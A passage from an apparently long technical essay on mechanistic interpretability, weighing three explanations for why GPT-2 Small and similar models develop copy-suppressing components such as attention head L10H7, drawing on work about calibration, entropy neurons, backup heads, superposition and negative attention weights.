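The theory also does not determine where in the model a correction should happen. The constructed example rules out a correction that only changes the copying heads' strength, but each head could in principle learn to detect the other's cue and write less when both are present.

### What L10H7 does to the model's confidence

If L10H7 corrects overconfidence, its output should make the model's predictions less confident and better calibrated. McDougall and colleagues tested both.

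They began with entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the vocabulary. It is zero when one token has all the probability. For each head in GPT-2 Small, they compared the entropy of the final prediction with the entropy after subtracting the head's output from the final sum. Most heads lower the entropy, as expected of components that help identify the next token. L10H7 raises it most noticeably, and L11H10 and L8H10 also stand out.

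This is weak evidence for the explanation, because a head that lowers the scores of the model's leading candidates will nearly always raise the entropy, whether or not the model was overconfident in them. Calibration is a better test because it compares confidence with accuracy. McDougall and colleagues plotted the model's predicted probabilities against how often the predictions were correct, then measured overconfidence on a scale where a perfectly calibrated model gets 0 and a model that is always completely certain gets 1. They removed each head's direct effect, recorded the change in this measure, and reversed its sign to get the head's contribution.

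McDougall and colleagues make two contradictory claims about the same score. The figure caption says that L10H7 decreases overconfidence while most other heads increase it. But the text says that removing L10H7's direct effect pushes the model from net overconfident to net underconfident, which would mean that the head increases overconfidence. The earlier version of the paper has the same contradiction.

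The caption is more likely to be correct than the sentence in the text. Removing L10H7 lowers the entropy, so the model concentrates its probability on fewer tokens. The head's weights also show that it suppresses words the model is already predicting. The sentence in the text would require the head to spread out the predictions while making them more overconfident, which could happen only if it reduced the model's accuracy even more than its confidence. Perhaps McDougall and colleagues meant that adding the head moves the model from overconfident to underconfident, but that is a guess.

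If the caption is correct, the result agrees with the explanation from the loss. L10H7's direct effect raises the loss on almost as many completions as it lowers it on, which also fits the explanation, because a useful correction can make most individual predictions slightly worse. In the constructed example, the ideal correction from 95.3% to 60% raises the loss from 0.05 to 0.51 in the 60% of cases where the token does come next, but lowers it from 3.05 to 0.92 in the other 40%.

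Treating the calibration result as an explanation of why the head formed has two problems. First, the rest of GPT-2 Small trained alongside L10H7, so the copying heads may have grown stronger because it was there. In that case, removing L10H7 after training would reveal more overconfidence than the model would have had if L10H7 had never formed. Second, the result is an average over all predictions, so it doesn't show whether the model specifically overpredicts copied words. A more direct test would compare the predicted and actual frequencies of words already in the text, with and without the head, at several points in training.

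McDougall and colleagues say that the effect on calibration may be incidental, in which case these heads are better thought of as suppressing copying than as calibrating the model. Their warning that a head's later use may not be the reason it formed applies here too. Their example is L10H7's suppression of related word forms, which may have appeared only after the head had formed.

### Neurons that lower confidence in every token at once

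Even if the loss rewards lower confidence, the network has other ways to achieve it, such as shrinking all the logits together. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found neurons that do this in the last layer of several models, including GPT-2 Small and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Earlier researchers had named them entropy neurons but hadn't established how they worked.

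These neurons have unusually large output vectors but almost no direct effect on the logits. Stolfo and colleagues found that they write almost entirely in directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero. GPT-2 Small has about a dozen such directions among its 768 dimensions. Writing there makes the residual stream larger without favouring any token. LayerNorm, the rescaling step before the unembedding, divides the stream by a measure of its size, so a larger stream causes it to shrink everything else in the stream more, including the part that produces the logits.

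To check this, Stolfo and colleagues replaced the activation of one neuron at a time with its average and measured the change in loss, then repeated the test with LayerNorm's scaling factor held fixed. Fixing the factor made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for six entropy neurons it removed a substantial part of the effect on loss, sometimes nearly all. Many studies measure only a component's direct effect with the scaling factor held fixed, which would miss these neurons.

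Neuron 11.2378 in GPT-2 Small (number 2378 in layer 11) behaves much like a hedge, slightly raising the loss when the model is right and preventing very high losses when the model is confidently wrong. It is also closely connected to copying. Stolfo and colleagues took 100 passages of 100 tokens, repeated each passage once, and studied the second copy, where induction heads make the model very confident. When they kept the neuron's activation in the second copy from rising above its average in the first, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%.

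They then disabled induction heads by forcing them to attend to the first token of the text. Disabling L5H1 clearly reduced the neuron's activation. Disabling two other induction heads as well brought the activation close to its level in the first copy. Some of the model's copying heads therefore help activate a neuron that reduces confidence in the copied prediction.

This strongly supports the claim that training produces components that correct overconfident copying. But it weakens the claim that the loss requires a head like L10H7, because a neuron that shrinks every logit can make some of the same correction. The neuron's activation varies across positions, so it can reduce confidence during repetition without flattening every prediction.

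But it can't completely replace token-specific suppression. In the three-word example, if "love" should have a probability of 40%, the model could either shrink all the logits to about a fifth of their size or lower the logit of "love" by 1.09.

| | "love" | "war" | "hate" | Loss if "war" is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.41 |
| All logits shrunk | 40.0% | 32.9% | 27.1% | 1.11 |
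| Only "love" lowered | 40.0% | 43.9% | 16.1% | 0.82 |

Both changes remove the same amount of probability from "love", but shrinking the logits also makes "war" and "hate" closer to equally likely. Shrinking is better if the model's whole ranking is unreliable (here, if "hate" is correct), and suppression is better if the model has overrated one repeated word but ranked the alternatives well. A network can therefore benefit from having both.

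Most of L10H7's benefit also appears to come from its direct effect on the logits, not from its effects on later components such as these neurons. When McDougall and colleagues removed only its effects through later components, the loss rose by 0.0016, compared with about 0.01 when they removed its direct effect. They didn't isolate its effect through the entropy neurons, so it would still be useful to remove L10H7 and see whether neuron 11.2378 becomes more active.

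Stolfo and colleagues also describe token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. These neurons move the prediction towards or away from the overall token frequencies in the training text, which the model falls back on when uncertain. One such neuron in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model brings the prediction closer to those frequencies by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model tends to predict common tokens more often than they occur. This neuron also corrects overprediction, but its effect depends on how common a token is, not on whether the token has already appeared in the text, so it can't single out "love" after "love and".

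More recent work suggests that models regulate confidence with more than these final-layer neurons. *Calibration Across Layers* (Joshi, Ahmad and Modi, 2025) examined how calibration changes across the layers of several open models. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) summarises its main finding as a correction phase in the late layers on multiple-choice questions. Suppressing heads, entropy neurons, or both could explain this phase.

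*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared entropy neurons in base models and in versions of those models with further training. It found largely the same neurons in both, with very similar weights, and concluded that entropy neurons can't explain why the two kinds of model differ in confidence. This isn't conclusive, because further training could change how active the neurons are. But since the weights are so similar, we can't tell much about how well calibrated a model is just by finding entropy neurons in it.

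### Backup heads: copying less when a token is already predicted

The other alternative to a suppressing head is a more selective copier. In the constructed example, the error arises because the second copier adds 3 even when the first has already raised the token. If the second copier were in a later layer, it could read the total and add only 0.41 in that case. The prediction would then be 60%, the same as with a suppressing head, without any component lowering the token. The example therefore shows that a later component that responds to the total is useful, but not that this component has to suppress the token.

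GPT-2 Small has heads that behave somewhat like this. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the model's preference for the correct name fell by only 5%, because other heads had begun to promote the name. Wang and colleagues selected the eight with the largest effect and called them backup name movers. Before the removal, four of the eight closely resembled name movers. Of the other four, two attended equally to both names and copied them, one attended more to the repeated name, and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses.

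Wang and colleagues think training is unlikely to select for perfectly redundant parts, and note that parts are more likely to look redundant when studied only on a narrow task. The differences among the eight heads fit this view. Copiers that respond to different cues will sometimes fire alone and sometimes together, which caused the double counting in the constructed example.

McDougall and colleagues compared the backup heads with the negative heads by examining how the name movers' output affects the attention of each.

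| | When name movers predict a name | Effect of attending to that name |
|---|---|---|
| Negative head | attends to it more | lowers its logit |
| Backup head | attends to it less | raises its logit |

Negative heads and backup heads both make the final logit less sensitive to the name movers. When the name movers write strongly, a negative head subtracts more and a backup head adds less, and the reverse happens when they write weakly. Both kinds of head therefore contribute to self-repair, in which later components partly compensate when a researcher removes an earlier one.

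To measure how much each contributes, McDougall and colleagues removed the name movers in layer 9 and recorded how far the direct effect of every later component shifted towards the correct name. They then divided each shift by the total. The two negative heads, L10H7 and L11H10, together accounted for 39%, almost all of it because they had less to suppress. The other 61% came from other components, including backup heads, so much of the network's adjustment to earlier predictions on this task happens outside the negative heads.

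The 39% figure comes from deleting heads from a finished model, which doesn't happen in ordinary use, so it doesn't show that negative heads formed to repair damage. Wang and colleagues suggested that the backup behaviour comes from dropout, which made it useful during training for parts of the network to compensate for one another. If they are right, backup heads may have formed for a reason unrelated to double counting. Dropout can't fully explain the negative heads, because they also formed in Pythia, which was trained without it.

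Suppression can also remove what earlier heads have already written, whereas a backup head can only withhold its own contribution. If a single copier in an earlier layer raises "love" too far, a later backup head can't lower it.

Heads in the same layer have a similar limit. They all read the same version of the residual stream, so none can respond to what the others write. Two of the three name movers, L9H6 and L9H9, are in layer 9. If together they overshoot, a backup head in layer 10 can avoid making the error worse, but only a component that writes in the opposite direction can reduce it. L10H7 can do that for the layer 9 heads, but not for the third name mover, L10H0, because L10H7 and L10H0 are in the same layer. Only a later component, such as L11H10, can correct any excess from L10H0.

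## Second explanation: suppression cleans up interference between overlapping features

The second explanation is that training builds suppressing components to undo interference between overlapping features. GPT-2 Small scores 50,257 tokens from a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so many token directions have to overlap, and writing along one of them also changes the scores of others. A head that lowers a token's score might be correcting one of these side effects.

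This could happen in two ways. In spill-over cleanup, a copying head raises the right token but also raises tokens with overlapping features, which a later component pushes back down. In deletion, a later component frees space by removing information that an earlier component wrote and no later layer uses. The two predict different behaviour, so L10H7 could fit one and not the other.

### Five features in two dimensions

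Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks to squeeze a list of features into fewer dimensions and then recover it. Each feature is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network computes

recovered features = ReLU(Wᵀ W x + b)

where x is the list of features, W compresses it, Wᵀ reads each feature back, b is a learned constant for each feature (the bias), and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W is one feature's direction, and the reading for a feature is the dot product of its direction with the compressed vector.

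The trained network has only two dimensions for five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, and it arranges their directions as a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. Suppose for simplicity that each direction has length 1. If only feature 1 is active, at full strength, each feature's reading is the cosine of the angle between its direction and feature 1's, which is 0, 72 or 144 degrees.

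| Feature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading when only feature 1 is active | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| After a bias of −0.31 | 0.69 | 0 | −1.12 | −1.12 | 0 |
| After ReLU | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reading when features 1 and 3 are both active | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

The ReLU alone removes the two negative readings, so negative interference causes no error here. The two positive readings are false positives, and the bias pushes them down to zero. The bias also reduces the true reading to 0.69, but the network can correct this by making the directions longer. With a length of 1.20 and a bias of −0.45, the readings become 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0. But a feature active at half strength would then read 0.28 instead of 0.5, so a bias negative enough to remove every false positive distorts weak signals. The trained networks end up with a slight negative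 bias.

In the last row, two non-adjacent features are active together, and the highest reading belongs to feature 2, which is inactive. No bias can fix that. The arrangement is still worthwhile because such inputs are rare. If each feature is active 5% of the time, exactly one feature is active on about 20% of inputs, and two or more on about 2%. Without the ReLU, storing more features than there are dimensions would never be worthwhile, and the network would learn only the two most important features.

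In the pentagon, a constant and a ReLU where each feature is read are enough to clean up the interference, without a separate component. But when Elhage and colleagues trained a network with a hidden layer of neurons to compute the absolute value of each feature, training did build a separate component. Some neurons handled two features at very unequal strengths. For example, a neuron might read feature A with weight 2 and feature B with weight −½, then write to A's output with weight ½ and to B's with weight 2. If A is 1 and B is 0, the neuron's activation is 2, so it correctly writes 1 to A's output but also writes 4 to B's, which should be zero. If B is −1 and A is 0, the activation is ½, and the neuron writes 1 to B's output and only ¼ to A's. Another neuron strongly lowers B's output when A would have raised it, and the final ReLU sets the negative result to zero.

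This is the clearest evidence that gradient descent can produce a dedicated suppressing part to clean up interference, but it comes from a tiny network with no residual stream or attention. The suppressing neuron is also in the same layer as the neuron that causes the interference, whereas L10H7 comes after the copying heads in layer 9. Because the suppressing neuron lowers B, the feature that A's activity wrongly raised, a head doing the same job in a language model would lower the neighbours of "love" but not "love" itself.

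### From features to token scores

The unembedding has the same geometry on a much larger scale. Suppose a copying head writes along the direction of "prisons". If all token directions have the same length, then

change in a neighbour's logit = change in the logit of "prisons" × cosine of the angle between the two directions

Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.036, positive or negative. Raising the logit of "prisons" by 3 would shift a typical unrelated token's logit by 0.11, and the most affected of the other 50,256 tokens would rise by only about 0.46. Related words overlap far more, with an average cosine of 0.52 in a sample of related pairs that McDougall and colleagues examined. At that overlap, raising "prisons" by 3 raises "prison" by 1.56, which multiplies its probability nearly fivefold relative to a token whose logit stays the same.

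Actual overlaps are probably larger than the random figures. In their 2021 framework for transformers, Elhage and colleagues report that embeddings and unembeddings mostly use a small fraction of the stream's dimensions, at least in models with a wide stream. A copying head also adds interference, because each head in GPT-2 Small passes everything it copies through 64 dimensions. If the head arranged tokens at random in that space, raising one token by 3 would shift a typical unrelated token by almost 0.4 and the most affected one by about 1.5. Training can find a better arrangement than a random one, but it can't keep all the tokens from overlapping in so few dimensions.

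Most of this spill-over does little harm, because raising a wrong token's logit increases the loss only in proportion to the token's probability. If a token has a probability of 0.01%, raising its logit by 1.56 adds about 0.0004 to the loss when some other token is correct. If it has a probability of 10%, the same rise adds 0.32. Interference is therefore worth correcting mainly when the neighbouring token is already plausible in the sentence. Words related to the copied word are most likely to be both neighbouring and plausible, since their directions are close to its direction and they often fit the same contexts.

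### Could the copying head avoid the spill-over itself?

As with the explanation from overconfidence, one objection to spill-over cleanup is that training could have adjusted the component that causes the problem. If raising "prisons" always raises "prison" by 52% as much, the copying head could learn to write a slightly different vector that points along "prisons" and partly away from "prison". This vector could raise "prisons" by 3 and leave "prison" unchanged while being only 17% longer than the original. A single component can therefore remove a fixed overlap between two tokens, much as the "weather" neuron in OPT raises some tokens and lowers others with one output vector.

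The correction also has to fit through the head's 64 dimensions, so the head can't cancel every unwanted overlap among the 50,257 tokens it has to copy. A later head or MLP layer could help by writing in directions that the copying head can't reach. Something similar happens in the tiny language model that completes ACETYLCHOLINE, where the direct path raises "utions" and the other paths bring it back down.

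A later component would also help if the right correction depends on the context. After "prisons" has appeared, the right word in a later sentence may be "prison", "prisons" or neither, so a copying head that always cancels the rise in "prison" will sometimes be wrong. A later component can respond to what the rest of the network has computed from the sentence, as the bias and ReLU respond to the total reading in the pentagon.

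Overlap between related words may be useful. Elhage and colleagues found that toy networks storing features that tend to occur together make the features' directions perpendicular if there is room, and otherwise place them close together. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) argues that a network can benefit from such overlap, because evidence for one feature is then also evidence for features that usually accompany it. In its experiments, which use synthetic data and ordinary internet text, the features form clusters of related meanings like those in language models. If "prison" and "prisons" overlap for this reason, raising both is often right, and a component that always removed the overlap would do harm.

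### Which words L10H7 lowers

If L10H7 mainly cleaned up spill-over, its OV table should have values near zero for the copied token and negative values for its neighbours. Instead, the copied token is usually among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowers most, both in the weights and on real text. Spill-over cleanup therefore can't be the head's main function.

However, McDougall and colleagues report that in 42% of the cases they examined in real text, the copied token was among the ten most suppressed tokens but was not the most suppressed. In 90% of those cases, the most suppressed token was a related form of the same word. They counted tokens as related if they differed only in capitalisation, a leading space or a plural ending, if they had the same root, or if they came from different ways of splitting a word into tokens. The copied token was among the ten most suppressed in about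 78% of all cases. If the 42% is also a share of all cases, the copied token was the most suppressed about 36% of the time, and a related form was the most suppressed about 38% of the time.

Overlap alone doesn't explain this ranking. The directions of "prison" and "prisons" have a cosine of 0.52, so if they were equally long and L10H7 wrote only against "prisons", "prison" would fall about half as much. For "prison" to fall further, its direction would have to be more than about 1.9 times as long, or the head would have to write more strongly against "prison" than against "prisons". McDougall and colleagues also conclude that overlap is only part of the explanation, and suggest that the head performs "semantic copy suppression", lowering every form of the word it attends to.

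There are at least three possible reasons why L10H7 suppresses related forms of a word. The first is spill-over cleanup, in which copying "prisons" has wrongly raised "prison" and L10H7 corrects the error. The second doesn't involve interference. A word that has appeared tends to reappear in some form, so the network may overpredict all of its forms, and L10H7 may correct each overprediction. The third is that L10H7 itself causes the interference. It too has only 64 dimensions, so it may be unable to lower one form of a word without lowering the others. Suppressing related words would then be a side effect of superposition rather than a remedy for it.

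A cosine of 0.52 is compatible with all three, because the words that a network has reason to treat alike also have overlapping directions. Some of the study's examples favour deliberate suppression. In a recipe that begins with "Wrap", the model wrongly favours "wrapping" after "carefully", where the text continues with "sealing". L10H7 attends to "Wrap" and lowers "wrapping". Since "wrapping" fits the grammar at that point and "Wrap" doesn't, the network has probably adapted the word to the sentence, rather than predicting it merely as a by-product of copying "Wrap". In another text, the head attends to "keley", the second half of "Berkeley" when the word has no space before it, and lowers the single token for the whole name. But the study presents these examples to illustrate semantic suppression and gives only the average overlap, so even "keley" and "Berkeley" may lie close together.

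The token-detecting neurons in OPT show the same ambiguity. In the examples Voita and colleagues give, one neuron in layer 10 of the largest model responds to "he", "him" and "himself" but lowers "his" most. "His" does not activate the neuron, so the neuron isn't simply lowering the tokens it detects. The "weather" neuron lowers the word fragments "bart" and "antry" slightly more than it lowers "weather". Lowering "bart" after "weather" has no obvious benefit to the network, so the cause is probably accidental overlap, which would mean that suppression also creates interference.

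### Deleting information that later layers don't need

The deletion version has a stronger argument for separate components. If an early layer writes something that the next few layers use but that would distort the final scores, one component has to add it and a later one has to subtract it. Adjusting the first component can't achieve this, because whatever it writes stays in the sum until something else cancels it.

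In their 2021 framework, Elhage and colleagues suggested that networks would benefit from such deletions. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the dimensions by 100 to 1, and just as many later neurons need to read from the same stream. The researchers saw hints of what they called memory management in some neurons, which write in nearly the opposite direction to the one they read, and in some heads, which attend mostly to the current token and write against what they read there. They also cautioned that such components might delete information only under certain conditions, in which case they would do more than general memory management.

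Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, measured deletion directly. They used a four-layer model with 512 dimensions and separate embedding and unembedding matrices. To track how much of a component's output remained in the stream, they calculated

projection ratio = (stream · output) / (output · output)

which is 1 if the output is fully present and 0 if nothing remains along its direction. For L0H2, a head in the first layer, the ratio stayed close to 1 through the first two layers and fell to 0.12 after the attention heads of the third. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote against L0H2, and in the median case they removed 90.7% of its output. In a quarter of cases, they subtracted more than L0H2 had added.

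Janiak and colleagues tested whether the six heads were responding to L0H2 by subtracting its output from the input to those heads' OV circuits, while leaving it in the residual stream. The ratio after the third layer rose from 0.12 to 0.91, so the heads had been reading L0H2's output and writing its negative. This is strong causal evidence of deletion, though only for one head in one small model. It doesn't show that the freed space was useful to later layers, which is the supposed reason for deletion.

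The same study found that deletion can look like promotion and suppression. For the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", L0H2's direct effect seems to favour "bottom" over "top". But when Janiak and colleagues gave the head input from unrelated texts, its apparent contribution hardly changed, so it could not have been using the sentence to choose between the words. Across a sample of texts, the direct effects of L0H2 and the erasing heads were correlated at −0.70, and the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of L0H2's effect on average. Someone who measured only direct effects could conclude that one circuit promotes "bottom" and another suppresses it, even though neither has much to do with the prediction.

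Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, suggests that much apparent opposition is of this kind. Across 18 models, he split each prediction into contributions from individual neurons and from the separate channels of each attention head. At the median, each unit of net support for the predicted token came from about eight units in favour and seven against. About three-quarters of what a layer adds to the stream is a fixed linear function of what it received, whatever the model is about to predict. Oskin concludes that most of the opposing contributions keep the stream organised rather than support a rival prediction. He also finds that the two lowest layers erase the input token from the direction that represents it and store the information elsewhere.

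The factor of seven should be treated with caution because an attention head's channels have no natural axes, and rotating them can change how much they appear to cancel without changing what the head writes. The total also doesn't separate upkeep from the kind of suppression that L10H7 performs. In the model that Oskin studied most closely, which has the same architecture as GPT-2 Small, eight components were enough to produce the predicted token when he set everything else at that position to zero. This suggests that the top prediction seldom depends on suppression. But zeroing everything else also removes promoting components whose side effects a suppressor might have to correct, and L10H7 mostly changes how confident the model is, not which token it ranks first.

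### Is L10H7 deleting something?

L10H7 can look like one of the erasing heads because it writes against a word that earlier heads have promoted, but its mechanism is different. The erasing heads read L0H2's output through their OV circuits and write it back with the sign reversed. L10H7 uses the current prediction only to choose where to attend, and it computes its output from the position where the word appeared earlier. On the indirect object task, the name movers write "Mary" at the end of the sentence, but L10H7 computes its output from the first mention of "Mary". It can therefore only oppose the word the name movers predicted, and can't simply reverse whatever they wrote.

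Deletion should help mainly by giving later components a cleaner stream to read, but most of L10H7's benefit comes from its direct effect on the logits. A deletion mechanism should also act once information is out of date, whether or not the model is predicting the corresponding word, but L10H7's attention depends strongly on the current prediction. In all these respects, L10H7 behaves like a component that corrects predictions.

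A head like L10H7 could still have first formed to remove one kind of leftover information, the embedding of the current token. This embedding stays in the stream unless something removes it. Because GPT-2 Small uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, the leftover embedding counts as evidence that the same token will come next, which is nearly always wrong. McDougall and colleagues propose, as one of their speculative theories, that negative heads form to suppress this prediction. This would fit the fact that the strongest negative heads they found were in GPT-2 Small and Stanford's GPT models, each of which uses one matrix for both steps. It would also fit L10H7's failure to suppress many function words, whose shorter embeddings produce less of this false evidence.

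The theory can't account for the negative heads in Pythia, which has separate matrices. It also doesn't describe what the finished L10H7 does in the proverb, where it lowers "love" at a position whose current token is "and". McDougall and colleagues suggest checking saved copies of a model from early in training to see whether the head begins by attending to the current token, which would mean that it started by removing leftover embeddings and took on copy suppression later. Loss fell slightly when they deleted the embedding after the first MLP layer, which shows that the leftover embedding does some harm in the finished model and that training had not removed it completely.

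### The missing test

No published experiment appears to test whether a suppressing head removes interference between overlapping features. Research on superposition has grown quickly, but it has concentrated on how networks store and separate features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, treats computing with overlapping features as a separate problem from representing them, and has a section on the gap between showing that something exists and showing that networks use it. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) studies toy models and treats positive overlap as the harmful kind, while *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) measures interference in language models with almost perpendicular features. Dahiya and Blondin test suppressing heads, but they choose them by swapping in outputs from sentences with a different name, which measures the heads'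 effect on the task and not whether they correct overlap.

A researcher could run such a test on an existing model by editing the output of the copying heads so that "prisons" rises as much as before but "prison" and other overlapping tokens don't rise with it. If L10H7 lowers "prison" to clean up spill-over, it should then lower "prison" much less. If the network predicts "prison" for other reasons, the head's effect should hardly change.

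Accidental overlaps would provide a cleaner comparison than related words. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained two copies of a toy network from different random starting points, each with 100 features in 20 dimensions. The weights that served a purpose were clearly positive in both copies, while the accidental weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. The researchers call the note preliminary and ask readers to place little confidence in it, but the same comparison could also work in language models. Suppression that corrects accidental overlap should fall on different unrelated tokens in each training run, depending on which directions happen to be close. Suppression of "prison" after "prisons" should recur in every run, so it can't show whether this explanation is right. The useful cases are the 10% in which the word that fell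 furthest was not a related form, but McDougall and colleagues don't say which words those were.

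## Third explanation: a network that sums its parts makes separate parts the easy solution

Overconfident copying and interference both explain why training would lower some logits, but neither requires a separate component to do it. The third explanation is that a separate component is the easiest correction for gradient descent to learn. Three features of the transformer could make it the easiest: the outputs of its components add up, its attention weights are never negative, and each component can respond only to what earlier ones have written.

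### Correcting a copying head without changing it

A head that copies "love" uses the same weights to copy thousands of other words. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) writes a head's OV matrix as the product of two smaller matrices. In GPT-2 Small, these together contain about 98,000 weights, or roughly two for each token in the vocabulary. Training therefore can't change how the head copies "love" without also changing how it copies other words. A new head can add its correction to the sum without changing those weights.

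Each component also gets its own gradient, which depends only on the texts where it is active. If a new head is active only where the model overpredicts "love", its gradient consistently pushes it to lower the word's probability, even if the copying head is right everywhere else.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two adjust together. Suppose a copying head is active in two equally common kinds of text. It should raise a word's logit by 3 in the first kind, but only by 1 in the second. The copying head starts at a strength of 3, and a new head, active only in the second kind, starts at zero. With squared error, used here for simple arithmetic, and very small training steps, the copying head first weakens to about 2.45, by which point the new head subtracts about 0.9. The copying head then recovers to 3, and the new head ends up subtracting 2. Without the new head, the copying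 head would settle at 2 and be wrong by 1 in both kinds of text.

The example understates how hard it is for the new head to learn, because it assumes that the head is already active in the right texts. A real head has to learn where to attend and what to write, and each is hard to learn without the other. If the head writes almost nothing, changing its attention barely affects the loss, and if it attends to the wrong words, the gradient does little to make it write against the right ones. An established copying head responds to the error much faster, so it would probably weaken further before the new head became useful.

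Additivity also doesn't explain why one of the parts subtracts. In the example, the network could instead use a copying head that always adds 1 and a second head that adds 2 more in the first kind of text. Both arrangements give exactly the right logits, and both add a new part without changing an old one. The choice between them may depend on which texts are easier to recognise. A head that adds more copying needs some sign that the text repeats its words, while a head that subtracts can use the strong prediction already in the residual stream.

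### An attention head can't reverse its effect on a word

A stronger reason for separate heads is that attention weights are never negative. A head that raises "love" by attending to it can therefore weaken that effect but not reverse it.

Suppose the network needs to raise the logit of "love" by 2 in a love letter, where the word recurs, and lower it by 2 in the proverb. A head with an OV entry of 4 can add 2 with an attention weight of 0.5 on "love". To subtract 2, it would need a weight of −0.5, which softmax can't produce. A second head with an entry of −4 can subtract 2 with a weight of 0.5.

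| | Love letter | Proverb |
|---|---|---|
| Change needed | +2 | −2 |
| Closest that one copying head can get | +2 (attention 0.5) | 0 (attention 0) |
| Copying head when there are two heads | +2 (attention 0.5) | +2 (attention 0.5) |
| Suppressing head | 0 (attention 0) | −4 (attention 1) |
| Total from the two heads | +2 | −2 |

In the two-head solution, only the suppressing head distinguishes the two texts. The copying head behaves the same way in both and needs no information about proverbs.

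Researchers disagree about how much this restriction matters. *ZeroS Linear Attention* (Lu, 2025) argues that positive weights allow only additive blending and that a single layer can't express subtraction. *Differential Backpack Language Models* (Skianis, Meladianos and colleagues, 2026) calls non-negativity a weak constraint in a standard transformer, because the matrices that determine what a head writes can have either sign. The first claim is largely about attention weights, which alone can only average what a head reads. The second is largely about the OV matrix, which can learn to turn that average into a subtraction. A single head can't easily switch between adding and subtracting as the text changes, but a layer with several heads doesn't have this problem, since one head can add while another subtracts.

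A single head could avoid the restriction if the stream at "love" differed enough between the love letter and the proverb. But in a model that reads from left to right, the stream at "love" can reflect only the text up to that word. It contains no information about the "and" that follows, what the model predicts after "and", or whether other heads will copy "love" too strongly later.

A head can also put most of its attention on a token that makes little difference, as Merullo and colleagues found L19H1 doing with the first token on Colored Objects. But this only brings the head's effect on the word to about zero. The first token has no earlier text to draw on, so the vector the head reads from it is the same in every text that begins with that token. The head can't use that vector to lower "love" in one of those texts and "Adobe" in another.

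Resting would often be enough if the network had only one copying head. That head could ignore "love" in the proverb, and the word would be about as likely as if it had never appeared. A negative contribution is useful when other heads have already copied the word, or when its recent appearance makes it less likely than usual. The sign restriction therefore makes a separate head a natural way to suppress the word, though it doesn't create the need for suppression.

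In principle, the same head could also raise "love" when it attends to the earlier word and lower it when it attends to the current position, where the stream holds the prediction itself. To lower it, the head would write the reverse of what it reads there, as the erasing heads in the four-layer model do. To do both, its OV matrix would have to treat a predicted word and an earlier input word in opposite ways, for most of the vocabulary, within 64 dimensions. The formula allows this, but L10H7 doesn't work this way.

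### Heads with negative attention weights

The most direct test of the sign argument is to allow negative attention weights and see whether single heads then both copy and delete. Lv and colleagues, in *More Expressive Attention with Negative Weights* (2024), introduced a design of this kind called Cog Attention. *Integral Transformer* (2025) gives its formula as

weights = sign(QKᵀ) × softmax(|QKᵀ|)

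where QKᵀ holds the matching scores between positions, and the multiplication is entry by entry. Suppose a head's scores for three words are 2, −2 and 0.5. Ordinary softmax gives weights of 0.81, 0.01 and 0.18, so the word with the negative score is almost ignored. Cog Attention gives 0.45, −0.45 and 0.10. The same OV matrix can then copy the first word and subtract the second.

Lv and colleagues examined what such heads do on the indirect object task. One Cog head, CH9.4, uses negative attention weights to delete the repeated name and leaves the correct one alone. They also scored whether heads' OV matrices tend to copy what they read or reverse it. CH9.4 scored 0.78, which indicates copying, so its deletion comes from the sign of its attention. The softmax head they compared it with scored −0.95, which indicates that the reversal is built into its OV matrix.

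This is good evidence that training can move the sign from one circuit to the other when the architecture allows it. But it doesn't show a single head doing both jobs. CH9.4 has an OV matrix suited to copying, yet the analysis shows it only deleting. Lv and colleagues also found that the weights in the last layer were all positive or all negative, which suggests that heads there rarely mixed signs even though the architecture allowed it. Their final design keeps ordinary softmax in the first and last layers.

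A second design, the Differential Transformer, computes two softmax patterns and subtracts a multiple of one from the other. Its designers wanted to cancel attention to irrelevant words, not to combine copying with suppression. Skianis and colleagues compared it with an ordinary transformer of the same size, about 70 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia text. The ordinary transformer had a perplexity of 21.09 and the differential one 21.00. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss, so lower is better, and these scores differ by about 0.004 in loss. Each model was trained only once, so a gap this small could be due to chance.

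They then put the same subtraction into a Backpack model, which stores several fixed vectors for each word, intended to capture different senses, and predicts the next token from a weighted sum of the vectors of the words so far. Non-negative weights are a much tighter restriction here because no later layer can reverse a vector. If "bank" appears in a text about finance, an ordinary Backpack can give the river sense zero weight but can't subtract it from the sum. With the subtraction, the weight on the river sense fell to −0.50 in a financial text, and average perplexity over three training runs improved from 24.60 to 23.52. Adding the two patterns instead of subtracting them achieved only 28% of this improvement, so most of the benefit came from allowing negative weights.

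The comparison suggests that ordinary transformers find adequate substitutes for negative attention. Skianis and colleagues also prove that a Backpack with one vector per word and non-negative weights can't produce some outputs that one with signed weights can. With more vectors per word, each with its own set of weights, the model can imitate negative weights by making some contributions cancel others. As expected, they found that the advantage of signed weights shrank in this case. This is close to the evidence the third explanation needs, because opposing parts replace a single part that could change sign. But these results cover only what the models can compute and how well they predict, and don't identify a pair of heads in an ordinary transformer that formed for this reason.

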